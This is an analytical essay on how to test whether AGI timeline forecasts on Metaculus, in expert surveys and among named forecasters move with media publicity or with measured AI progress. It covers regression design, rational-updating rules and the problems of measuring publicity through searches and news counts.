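# Testing whether AGI forecasts follow media attention or measured AI progress

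## The question: do AGI forecasts respond to publicity or to progress?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do at least as well as they can, but researchers have never agreed on an exact definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation review that language models mostly drafted and its human authors checked, uses the term for systems that match or beat humans at most economically valuable work. An AGI forecast is a probability distribution over when such a system will arrive, with some chance by 2028, a larger chance by 2035 and so on. Most people quote only the median, the date by which the forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of having arrived, which doesn't show how widely the distribution is spread. In mid-2026, for example, about 1,900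 people had forecast the first general AI system on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. Their combined median was November 2030, and the middle half of the distribution ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

Crowd platforms like Metaculus take predictions from anyone, and the combined forecast can change daily. Surveys ask hundreds or thousands of AI researchers a fixed set of questions, a year or more apart. Expert panels question the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* comes from the eighth round of one such panel, which also includes members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events. Some individuals also publish their own forecasts and revise them. Daniel Kokotajlo, for instance, moved his median forecast for an AI that could replace a company's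 software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

These forecasts have moved much earlier, but not steadily. According to Sarma and colleagues, the Metaculus median was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026. The median in surveys of AI researchers moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023. During 2025, the Metaculus date moved later, from July 2031 to November 2033, but by the middle of 2026 it was earlier than July 2031.

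### Two accounts of the swings

Within eighteen months, AGI forecasts about the next decade moved two years earlier and then two years later. One explanation is that forecasters learn from evidence about AI systems. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes career advice and research on AI, gave this explanation in a podcast episode recorded in January 2026. According to the episode, OpenAI's first reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering, could suddenly do things in late 2024 at which earlier models had failed badly. Forecasters moved their dates earlier because they hoped that training on easily checked problems in mathematics and code would carry over to messier work. Over 2025 it became clear that the skill did not carry over to tasks such as booking a flight or organising an event. More than two thirds of the improvement also turned out to come from letting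 models reason for longer, and the world did not have enough chips to repeat that increase. On this account, these findings led forecasters to move their dates later.

The other account is that excitement and disappointment sway forecasters, and the same episode offers some support for it too. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale of model ability that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks, rose about twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Much of the press treated GPT-5 as proof that progress had stopped, but it sat in the middle of the faster trend. The mood went from euphoria to gloom while the index kept rising. In an update added when the mood swung back in February 2026, 80,000 Hours attributed some of the new urgency to "hype feeding on itself" and expected the change in mood to exceed the change in capabilities.

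One well-informed observer offered both explanations for the same swings. The technical reasons are good, but the observer assembled them after the forecasts had moved and admitted to not being very confident in them. Anyone who follows AI closely can find a technical reason for a revision in either direction, so asking forecasters why they changed their minds will not settle whether they responded to publicity or to progress.

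Some forecasts are themselves publicity, which further complicates the question. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in January 2025 that the company now knew how to build AGI, his statement was both a prediction and a news story. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, notes that company leaders are selected for optimism and have funds to raise. The scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over AI research in 2027, drew enormous coverage, although its writers expected the first big milestone about a year and a half later than it occurs in the story. Readers who took the date from the headlines therefore got an earlier one than the forecasters believed.

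### The test, written as an equation

Publicity and progress usually rise together, so forecasts would move the same way whichever one forecasters were responding to. Telling the two explanations apart requires cases where one changes without the other. In January 2026, for example, Moltbook, a social network with more than a million AI agents as members, went viral. Sarma and colleagues recount that security researchers then found that humans were directing much of the activity. The episode drew a burst of attention but involved little new capability. Forecasters who respond to evidence of progress should barely change their dates after such a burst, while those who respond to publicity should predict AGI sooner, and should not change their dates after a real advance that newspapers ignored.

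A regression, which is a statistical method for splitting the movement in one quantity among several possible sources, turns this into an equation:

*forecast change = a + b × publicity change + c × capability surprise + error*

Forecast change is the number of months by which the median date moved earlier over a period such as a quarter, and it is negative if the date moved later. Publicity change is the rise or fall in public attention to AI over the same period, in searches, press articles or investment news. The error is everything else that moved the forecast, and *a* is the average forecast change in a quarter when publicity did not change and AI did exactly what people expected.

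Capability surprise is measured progress minus the progress that forecasters expected beforehand. The equation leaves out expected progress because forecasters have already built it into their dates. The surprise can be large even when everyone expects fast progress. METR, a research organisation, measures AI by its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given success rate. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that most forecasters expected the horizon at 80% success to reach three hours by the end of 2026. Models reached it in April. A stronger example came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) worked out how much of that speed-up AI itself was causing.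 Even under their most aggressive model, which was less than three months old, the chance of so large an effect had been below 4%. They all moved their forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027, and named the METR report as the biggest single reason.

The test estimates the coefficients *b* and *c*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *b* is 3 months for each doubling of press coverage and *c* is 2 months for each point by which models beat expectations on some index. Take two quarters in which models beat expectations by the same two points, but coverage stayed flat in one and doubled in the other. The equation predicts that the median date came forward three months further in the quarter with the doubled coverage. "Holding the other fixed" means comparing periods in the record like these, when the surprise was similar but the publicity differed. If the two always moved together,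 the regression would provide little information about their separate effects.

If the evidence account is right, *c* should be positive and *b* close to zero once both measures are in the equation. If the excitement account is right, *b* should be positive and *c* small. Both could also be positive, which I think is the most likely result for any group of people, and then the interesting question is how large each is.

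A forecaster can have a small *c* without ignoring evidence. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because they disagree about what benchmarks reveal. Its examples are Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued publicly that AGI is several decades away. For someone with Erdil's view, even a spectacular score is only modest evidence about AGI and justifies only a modest revision.

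### What "hype-driven" means

For the regression, a forecast is hype-driven if publicity moves it by more than the information in that publicity justifies. This definition is narrower than everyday usage, where hype means exaggeration and calling a forecast hype usually means that its date is too early.

The second half of that definition matters, because publicity usually contains some information. A newspaper report that an AI has solved a famous problem is a perfectly good reason to revise a forecast, for a reader who had not heard. The next five hundred articles about the same result add very little. If a forecaster moves six months on the first report and another six as the coverage piles up, nearly all of the second six months is hype. In terms of the equation, *b* is a sum of two parts:

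*b = b(warranted) + b(excess)*

The warranted part is the revision that someone with the same prior beliefs would make after weighing the content of the coverage and counting each piece of news once. The forecast is hype-driven when the excess part is above zero. A regression estimates only the sum of the two parts, so *b* can be positive even when forecasters read the news carefully.

The definition also covers pessimism. A forecaster who pushes their AGI forecast back five years because columnists all call the technology a failure, even though the columns contain no new information, is as hype-driven as one who moves it earlier during a boom.

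### Why rational revisions are unpredictable

A second way to detect hype uses a basic property of rational belief, which is that a forecast should equal the average of the forecasts it might become, weighted by their probability. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2035 and expects an important test result next month. A good result would raise the forecast to 50%, a bad one would lower it to 30%, and the two are equally likely. The average is 40%, which matches today's forecast. If the two equally likely outcomes were instead 50% and 44%, the average would be 47%, and the forecaster would have no reason to keep saying 40% until the result arrived.

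In symbols, let *p(t)* be the probability that a forecaster assigns to AGI by some fixed date, given all the information *I(t)* available at time *t*. Then

*E[p(t+1) | I(t)] = p(t)*

where *E* stands for the expected value. The best guess of tomorrow's probability is today's. It follows that nothing already known at time *t* should help anyone predict the direction of the next revision, and last month's headlines were already known. If heavy coverage in March regularly predicts that forecasts will move earlier in April, or that they will fall back in June, then the forecasters are handling the coverage badly.

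FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, which tracks the published dates of named forecasters, invokes the same rule. Every forecaster in its sample who revised between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. That alone doesn't break the rule, since they had all seen the same new models, and shared news moves people in the same direction. It would break the rule if somebody had known in January which way they would all move. The author reports something close to this, a feeling of knowing the direction of the next update, and sensibly takes the feeling as a reason to update at once.

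Longer runs of revisions are harder to judge. A companion post, *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026*, shows that most of the named forecasters moved earlier in 2023 and 2024, several then moved later in 2025, and those who revised in early 2026 moved earlier again. In hindsight, these phases look like shifts in mood, but a string of surprises in the same direction would look the same, and three phases are far too few to tell the difference. Hype is no easier to identify as it happens. In February 2026, 80,000 Hours judged that the swing towards early dates was probably overshooting, which implied that some of it would reverse. Instead, the Metaculus median had moved more than two years earlier by the middle of the year, and in November Lifland and colleagues also brought their dates forward.

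The rule holds exactly for probabilities, but a rational forecaster's median date can drift predictably. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each year that begins without it. The median is then always about six and a half years away, so every year without AGI pushes the median date back by a year. The probability rule averages over all possible futures, including those in which AGI arrives next month, whereas the available record comes only from years in which it did not arrive. This drift is not evidence of hype. In the equation it goes into *a*, which for this forecaster would be about minus three months a quarter.

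### Accuracy, bias and movement

People arguing about AI hype tend to conflate three questions. The first is accuracy, or how close forecasts come to what happens. The second is bias, or whether forecasts are too early or too late on average. A forecaster who is ten years early half the time and ten years late the other half is unbiased but very inaccurate. The third is what makes forecasts change, and the regression addresses only this question.

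Nobody can yet score AGI forecasts for accuracy or bias, because AGI under most definitions has not arrived. People score nearer-term predictions instead. Todd, who was accused in early 2025 of believing company hype, reviewed such predictions from the past eighteen months and found that nearly everyone had underestimated how fast AI would progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% a year before that date and 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those, the Navier–Stokes problem,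 in September 2026. Zvi (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that a week before that proof, forecasters still expected the result in 2035.

This is strong evidence against the common complaint that forecasters were misled and predicted too much too soon. It doesn't show what made them revise their forecasts. An invented forecaster, Ruth, knows about AI only from the newspapers. Her median date for AGI starts at 2050. After a month of front-page stories about a new chatbot, she moves it to 2044. When the coverage fades, she drifts back to 2049, and after a celebrity argues with an AI on television, she moves to 2043. Throughout this period, AI does only what the people who measure it expected. In this example, AGI then arrives in 2035.

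Ruth's forecasts are driven entirely by hype, with a large *b* and a *c* of zero. Her predicted dates are also always at least eight years too late. Media attention made her forecasts more accurate, since she was least wrong when she was most excited. A critic who dismissed her dates as hype would be right about why they moved but wrong to conclude that AGI was further off than she said. Someone who scored only her errors would think she was cautious and would not learn that news coverage moved her forecasts.

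## Turning AGI forecasts into a series of changes

The outcome variable in the regression is the change in forecast, but forecasters publish levels, which may be a date, a probability or a whole distribution. Subtracting last quarter's median date from this quarter's mixes changes of mind with the effects of time passing, turnover among the forecasters and how a platform combines predictions.

### The available series

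Metaculus has run two suitable questions since 2020, both of which accept new predictions at any time. Question 5121, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), had about 1,900 forecasters in December 2026. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves a copy of its rules. Among other things, a single AI system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges actively try to unmask it, assemble a model Ferrari given a suitable robot body and readable instructions, and average at least 90% on a broad set of test questions. Question 3479, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), sets an easier standard.

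AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports its first survey, from 2016, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Respondents estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three points on a probability curve. The survey team fitted a curve to each person's points, then averaged the curves. The 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys yield only two changes, far too few for a regression.

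The Forecasting Research Institute surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. But the subject changes from one wave to the next. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) covered science and medicine, and Wave 4, described in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, covered AI research. The panel did not forecast a date for AGI until Wave 8, in April and May 2026, so that wave provides a starting level but no change.

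Some named individuals revise their forecasts more often, but FutureSearch found that most famous people in AI either make no specific prediction or never update the one they made. The AI Futures Project is an exception. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), each author assigned their own weights to three methods of forecasting when AI will automate coding, and a shared model converted the weights into dates.

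| Series | Frequency | Forecasters | What has to arrive | How forecasts are combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus 5121 | Continuous since August 2020 | About 1,900 | One system that passes an adversarial Turing test, a robotics task and written tests | Recent predictions weigh more |
| Metaculus 3479 | Continuous since January 2020 | About 1,700 (October 2025) | One "weakly general" system that meets four criteria, including a Turing test | Recent predictions weigh more |
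| LEAP | Monthly, but AGI date only in Wave 8 | 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public (Wave 2) | Most panelists agree that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost | Median of each group |
| AI Impacts | 2016, 2022, 2023 | 2,778 (2023) | Machines better and cheaper than workers at every task | Average of individual curves |
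| AI Futures Project | Roughly quarterly | A few named authors | Automation of coding, then of AI research | Separate forecast for each author |
| FutureSearch tracker | Whenever someone revises | Named individuals | Most purely cognitive labour automatable at better quality, speed and cost | Separate forecast for each person |

Only the Metaculus questions offer enough periods for a regression on one series, with about 25 quarters for question 5121. Metaculus (2023) opened its database of combined forecasts to outside programs, and documentation for the current version explains how anyone with an access token can retrieve the full history of a question's community forecast. skills.sh, a directory of instructions for AI agents, lists a command that packages the data as spreadsheet files. The series to use is labeled "recency_weighted", which christian identifies as the community prediction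 in *Updates to Metaculus API*.

Anyone who downloads a forecast's history should keep the file, because a later download can give a different result. In a comment on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, a reader fitted a straight line to the history of Metaculus question 5121 and found that the predicted date was moving earlier by 6.5 years per calendar year. After a second download, the figure was 5.5. Using only the predictions from 2022 onwards made it 16.

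### Why the median date recedes

The forecaster who gave AGI a 10% chance in each year had a median date that receded without any news. How fast a median recedes depends on the shape of the forecast. The simplest case is a constant hazard *h*, which means that in any short stretch of time before AGI arrives, the chance of arrival is *h* times the length of the stretch in years. The probability that AGI is still absent *t* years from now is then e^(−ht). The median is the point where this probability reaches one half:

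*e^(−ht) = 1/2, so t = ln 2 / h ≈ 0.693 / h*

With *h* = 0.069, the median is ten years away. That interval doesn't depend on today's date, so the median date moves one day later for each day that passes without AGI.

Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters have historically tended to place AGI roughly 15 to 25 years away, and they leave open whether recent survey results continue that habit or reflect real learning. But a forecaster who assumes a constant hazard of 0.035 would answer "twenty years" every year for decades without being inconsistent, even if 0.035 was a poor estimate.

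Most people's hazard isn't constant, and then the median recedes at a different speed. Let S(t) be the probability, at the outset, that AGI has not arrived by time *t*. After *s* years without AGI, the new median *m* solves

*S(m) = S(s) / 2*

because half of the probability that remains must lie beyond it. Differentiating both sides with respect to *s*, and using the fact that the hazard is the probability density divided by S, gives

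*speed of recession = dm/ds = h(s) / h(m)*

This ratio is the hazard now divided by the hazard at the median date. It is one if the hazard is constant, and close to zero if the forecaster thinks AGI is very unlikely soon and quite likely around the median date.

Suppose a bell-shaped forecast is centred ten years ahead, with a standard deviation of three years. After five years without AGI or any other news, its median is only two months later. The constant-hazard forecaster started with the same median, but theirs is now five years later. Two people can therefore start with the same date, learn the same things and end up almost five years apart.

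The ratio can also exceed one. The Metaculus distribution from mid-2026 put a quarter of its probability before March 2028, half before November 2030 and three quarters before October 2036. Suppose a single forecaster held those beliefs and March 2028 arrived without AGI or other news. With the first quarter of the probability eliminated, the new median would be the date at which the original distribution reached 62.5%, around 2033. The median would have receded by two or three years in about twenty months. In a regression on raw median dates, this could look like a collapse in confidence.

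LEAP's date is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, so it can stay the same when the overall forecast changes. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked for the probability that, before 2100, most panelists will agree AGI exists, then for the year in which this would happen if it does. The experts' median answers were 80% and 2050. Someone who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, half of 80%, and their overall median would be around 2057. If the 80% dropped to 70% and the conditional dates stayed the same, the overall median would move to about 2063, but the published date would still be 2050.

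### Probabilities for a fixed date

The alternative is to track the probability that AGI arrives by a fixed date, such as the end of 2035. The rule that rational revisions are unpredictable applies directly to this probability.

The constant-hazard forecaster shows how the rule works as a fixed deadline approaches. With *h* = 0.069 and ten years left, the probability of AGI by the deadline is about 50%. If a year passes without AGI, the probability falls to 46%, because only nine years remain. But at the start of that year there was a 7% chance that AGI would arrive during it, which would have raised the probability to 100%. The average of these two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is 50%.

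Some downward drift remains even here, because the record contains only years without AGI. The drift is about one percentage point a quarter for this forecaster, and almost none for the one with the bell-shaped forecast until the likely years are near. A researcher who has the full distribution can calculate the drift and subtract it. The same correction is possible for a median, but it depends on the hazard at two separate points, and it is hard to estimate either from only a median date and two quartiles.

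The date must stay fixed, because "AGI within ten years" covers a window that moves with the calendar. For the bell-shaped forecast, the ten-year probability rises from 50% to 95% over five uneventful years only because the window has moved over the peak.

The drawback of fixed-date probabilities is that they can't move much further toward zero or one once they are close. A forecaster who gives AGI a 2% chance by 2028, for example, can lower that forecast by at most two percentage points. It helps to follow several dates at once and to measure changes in log odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). On that scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is a much larger revision than a rise from 50% to 52%.

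### The composition effect

A group forecast can also change because new people join, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose five regulars on a forecasting site have median AGI dates of 2032, 2036, 2040, 2048 and 2060, so the group median is 2040. After a chatbot makes the front pages, four newcomers join with medians of 2028, 2029, 2030 and 2031. The group median moves eight years earlier, to 2032.

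In the regression, this jump would appear as an effect of publicity, and in a sense publicity did cause it. But under the excitement account, people revise their beliefs when coverage surges, and here coverage only changed who took part. This matters for question 5121 because many new forecasters joined it in 2022.

Metaculus questions on related subjects show how much forecasts can depend on who answers. In October 2025, the median forecast was October 2027 for weakly general AI and June 2033 for general AI, more than five and a half years later. On a third question, 332 forecasters put the first superintelligent AI less than three years after weakly general AI. A superintelligent system should also qualify as general AI, so these answers seem inconsistent. The questions' criteria differ, and the difference between two medians need not equal the median gap, but a commenter on *Some global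 catastrophic risk estimates* gives a simpler reason for such inconsistencies on Metaculus, which is that different users predict on each question.

The remedy is to follow the same people over time, calculating each person's revision before combining them, so that newcomers count only from their second forecast. In the example, the five regulars' revisions are all zero, so the group's is too. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of 296 researchers that also went back to people who had answered in 2016. Its team believed this was the first use of the remedy in AI forecasting. LEAP can do the same from wave to wave. In Wave 8, it compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who had also completed Wave 1, though on AI's social impact and not on the date of AGI.

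Even a panel needs this matching. LEAP began with about 340 experts, of whom 277 answered Wave 2. If the experts who skip a survey are those least interested in AI that month, the median moves because the respondents have changed, as happens on an open site. Matching removes that movement, but the result describes only the people who keep answering.

Applying the remedy to Metaculus requires individual predictions, but the platform's public history gives the combined forecast instead. The data also include the number of forecasters, so a researcher can at least see when a jump in the median coincides with a jump in participation.

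Named forecasters are useful as data mainly because they have no composition effect. But some of their revisions come from neither news nor mood. For instance, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project changed its model to account for software improvements taking effect only after further training, a correction it could have made in any quarter.

### Recency weighting and stale predictions

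The combined Metaculus forecast responds to a revision slowly. Metaculus keeps each person's latest prediction, ranks these from the oldest (*n* = 1) to the newest (*n* = *N*), and gives each a weight proportional to

*e^√n*

About √*N* people must predict or update before the community forecast changes substantially, or about 44 people when *N* is 1,900. Of 1,900 standing predictions, the newest 59 carry half of the total weight and the newest 190 carry nine tenths.

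Old predictions rarely drop out of the calculation. By default, Metaculus withdraws a prediction after 10% of the question's lifetime unless its owner confirms it. Question 5121 closes in December 2199, so 10% of its lifetime is about 18 years, and no prediction is that old yet. A date that someone entered in 2021 and forgot about still counts, with very little weight, even if they would now choose a later one.

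Suppose all 1,900 forecasters learn something that makes them want to move their AGI dates twelve months earlier, but only ten of them update their forecasts each week. If the combined forecast were a weighted average, it would move by about 1.3 months in the first week, 1.2 in the second and 1.1 in the third. Half of the revision would take six weeks, and nine tenths would take nineteen.

Everyone in this example revised once, immediately and correctly, but the published series shows a long run of small moves in the same direction. This serial correlation makes each week's change a good predictor of the next. As a result of aggregation alone, a test based on the rule that rational revisions are unpredictable would show a violation, and last month's headlines would appear to forecast this month's revisions. Quarterly data reduce the problem, and the regression has to correct for any remaining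 correlation.

A worse problem is that the delay depends on publicity. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, written by a Metaculus employee, points out that a prediction loses weight as later predictions arrive, not as time passes. If a famous product launch brings 200 people to question 5121 in a weekend, their predictions immediately take over nine tenths of the weight. After an equally important technical result that no newspaper covered, the same turnover might take four months. In a monthly series, forecasters who gave both events the same importance would seem to care mainly about the famous one. This biases the comparison towards finding hype. Fixed-date probabilities and a count of forecasters don't remove the bias, but individual predictions with their dates would.

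### Wording and definitions

The same people can give very different dates for what seems to be the same event. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for machines that could fully automate every occupation was 2116, 69 years later. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the second date should be little or no later than the first.

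Much of the effect of question wording cancels out in a series of changes. If a certain wording always adds ten years to a forecast, it adds them to both dates, so subtracting one date from the other removes them. Wording still distorts the series if it changes between rounds or determines which news counts.

A question's wording determines which news is relevant to its forecasts. Question 5121, for example, requires one system to meet every criterion, including a robotics task, so the date depends on whichever criterion is met last. A forecaster who thinks that assembling the model car is the hard part should barely react when AI proves a famous theorem, but should react strongly to progress in robot hands. If the regression measures capability with mathematics and coding benchmarks, this forecaster will have a small *c* despite following the evidence closely.

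The difficulty with question 3479 is that it depends on a test that might never take place. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the hardest of the question's four criteria is passing a Turing test equivalent to the one for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot competition. It is the only criterion with an opponent trying to make the machine fail. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), was resolved as "ambiguous". People who forecast 3479 therefore have to guess both what AI will be able to do and what administrators would accept as an equivalent test.

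In an early wave of LEAP, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and predicted what percentage of the panel would then choose each one as the best match. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by a critic who writes as titotal, explains why this was wrong. One panelist might see a 23% chance that progress will be so dramatic that everybody votes "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody does. Another might be certain that the outcome will be debatable and 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". Both would answer 23%, but the second sees no chance that rapid progress wins the vote. The institute corrected its report, and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, has a note on the new wording.

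Critics also objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious, since it has AI doing about half of the freelance software jobs that take a skilled person eight hours, and robots making coffee in some homes. One of the researchers replied that choosing the slow scenario as "best matching" also covers anything slower. That is a fair defence of using the question to measure forecasts at one point in time, but a weaker defence of using it to measure changes, because a panelist who went from expecting almost no progress to expecting the slow scenario would give the same answer both times.

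The AGI question in Wave 8 avoids the first error because panelists gave a probability that a majority would agree, but they were still forecasting a vote. A panelist who came to think the others were easily impressed should have named an earlier date, even if their view of the technology had not changed.

Forecasts also differ in which obstacles they take into account. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Metaculus forecasters don't assume this, and the factors they had cast the most votes on by March 2026 included a Chinese war with Taiwan and strong American regulation of AI companies. News of either could move the forecast on question 5121 by years, though it would be neither publicity for AI nor a measure of its abilities. The same news should not affect the AI Futures dates. FutureSearch puts its named forecasters on one chart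 under a single definition, but concedes that for some of them the fit is "a bit of a stretch". It is therefore safest to use the chart only to see when each person's forecast moved and in which direction.

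## Measuring publicity: searches, press coverage and investment news

Estimating *b* requires a measure of publicity for every quarter since 2020. Most researchers would start with Google searches or article counts, which are cheap and go back far enough. But both can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to excitement about AI.

### Google searches

Google Trends is a free service that shows how popular a search term was in each week or month. deHaan, Lawrence and Litjens (2024), in *Measuring Investor Attention Using Google Search*, write out its formula, which in simplified form is

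*index(t) = 100 × share(t) / largest share in the window*

where the share is searches for the term divided by all Google searches in the same place and period. The index therefore doesn't show how many people searched, and it can fall while searches for the term rise, if other searches grow faster. The largest share also depends on the dates the user asks for, so a new record lowers every earlier value. Within a single download, taking logarithms solves this, because the largest share cancels out:

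*log index(t) − log index(t−1) = log share(t) − log share(t−1)*

Rounding is another problem. Google Trends reports whole numbers, so if a term was a hundred times as popular in 2026 as in 2020, most of 2020 will read 0 or 1, and interest could double during 2020 without changing the index. Downloading shorter, overlapping windows and joining them recovers some of the detail.

Google calculates the index from a sample of searches and adds small random fluctuations to protect privacy. It draws a new sample each day, so the same request gives different numbers on different days. Medeiros and Pires (2021), in *The Proper Use of Google Trends in Forecasting Models*, downloaded ten years of Brazilian searches for "GDP Growth" three times, and two of the series had a correlation of only 0.496. The averages of two separate sets of seven downloads had a correlation of 0.92. The numbers for very popular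 terms vary much less.

Averaging can't correct for changes in Google's methods. Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025), in *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*, list changes in 2011, 2016 and 2022. The last, in January 2022, raised reported volumes and falls in the middle of the Metaculus record. In their data on flu searches, the number of zeros also jumped by 40% in early 2024. If a regression doesn't account for these dates, a change in Google's software could look like a change in public interest. Google (2025) has begun testing a data feed that keeps one scale across requests, so researchers wouldn't have to join windows. But it covers only the latest 1,800 days. In December 2026 that reaches back to about January 2022, well over a year after question 5121 opened.

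### The choice of search term

The obvious search term, "AGI", is a poor measure of interest in artificial general intelligence because in the United States it also stands for adjusted gross income, a line on the tax return. Searches for it are therefore likely to rise every spring, whatever happens in AI. deHaan and colleagues studied the same problem with stock tickers, the short codes that identify companies on an exchange. Using data on 2.7 billion website visits, they found that 69% of Google searches for the tickers of large American companies led to sites unrelated to investing. They estimated that investors made just 6% of the searches for "CAT", the ticker of the machinery maker Caterpillar. Adding the word "stock" to the ticker cut the average share of irrelevant searches to 20%.

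Tracking searches for "AGI timeline" would be a similar fix, but Google reports a zero when very few people search for a term, and a series of mostly zeros is useless. Google's "topics" are a better option. They group spellings, translations and related words under one heading, which is why the OECD uses them for its charts of interest in AI, according to its note *Google Trends Data*. A topic for artificial general intelligence should exclude most searches about adjusted gross income, the tax term with the same abbreviation.

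Many people who search for "ChatGPT" just want to open it. Ahrefs' *ChatGPT Gets Googled More Than YouTube, Instagram, Facebook, and TikTok* (2026) put searches at about 460 million a month by August 2025, including phrases such as "chatgpt login". *From Search to GenAI Queries* (2026) shows that American searches for ChatGPT in Google's science category follow the academic year, much as searches for "kinetic energy" do. This seasonal pattern should have no bearing on AGI forecasts. Seasonal adjustment can remove it, but not the effect of growth in the number of users. The ChatGPT topic also starts too late. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) could track ChatGPT as software only from 18 June 2023, more than six months after its launch.

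The use of search volume to measure attention comes from finance. Da, Engelberg and Gao (2010), in *In Search of Attention*, argued that an article in the *Wall Street Journal* doesn't guarantee that anyone read it, whereas a person who types a ticker into Google is certainly paying attention. They compared each week with the recent past:

*abnormal search = log(index this week) − log(median index over the previous eight weeks)*

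In a sample of about 3,000 American stocks from 2004 to 2008, jumps in abnormal search came before temporary rises in share prices.

With this formula, a permanent rise in AI searches drops out within two months, so steady growth in chatbot use matters less. But deHaan and colleagues warn that it doesn't remove irrelevant searches. If a month has 90 million searches by people logging in to ChatGPT and 10 million by people curious about AI, doubling the second group raises the total by only 10%. In an earlier month with 1 million login searches and the same 10 million from curious people, the same doubling would have raised the total by 91%. The measure therefore becomes less sensitive to excitement about AI as routine use of ChatGPT grows, which distorts *b*.

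### Counting articles

Article counts record what editors published, whether or not anyone read it. Researchers can count articles in single newspapers or in large databases of online news such as GDELT and Media Cloud. *A computational mapping of global digital discourse on ChatGPT*, for example, uses 141,509 articles from GDELT, in more than 100 languages, from the two years after ChatGPT's launch.

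A keyword search finds many articles that have little to do with AI. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, searched twelve news outlets for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and got 48,201 articles, including some about Air India. They had a language model name each article's three central topics and kept the 8,924 articles where AI was one of them. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 15,539 articles published by 18 of the most visited English-language news sites in the six months on either side of ChatGPT's launch. Of these, 4,827 were complete or near-complete duplicates, and another 4,525 didn't mention AI in their text. After cleaning, the monthly average was 132 articles before the launch and 842 after it.

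Duplicate articles are useful for this test because a reprint adds publicity without adding information, though most studies delete them. It is better to keep the number of distinct stories and the average number of articles per story as separate series. Forecasters who count each piece of news once should respond only to the number of stories.

Article counts can also change because a news database adds or drops sources. If it adds 500 websites in March, it will record more AI articles in April even if no outlet has changed its coverage. This is the composition effect again, and following a fixed set of outlets again removes it. Dividing those outlets' AI articles by all the articles they published then corrects for changes in their total output.

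Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, avoided the problem by using only the *New York Times*. They took more than 3 million articles from 1986 to 2016 and divided the number about AI each year by that year's total. The share fell from 1987, at the start of an AI winter (a slump in the field), reached its lowest point in 1995 and climbed steeply from 2009. A single newspaper gives a consistent series, but the series depends on one newsroom's interests, and newsrooms differ a lot. In Ryazanov and colleagues' collection of articles, BuzzFeed's coverage of AI roughly tripled after ChatGPT's launch, while only about 1% of the Fox News articles in the collection were published before the launch.

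### Volume, tone and direction

More coverage does not always imply earlier forecasts. For instance, a reader who believed the gloomy press about GPT-5 should have moved their AGI date later. A regression on the volume of coverage alone averages such episodes with periods of optimistic coverage, so its estimate of *b* could be near zero even if forecasters believed all the coverage.

Published studies usually deal with this by measuring tone. Fast and Horvitz paid three people to rate each of more than 8,000 paragraphs on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic. Over the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one.

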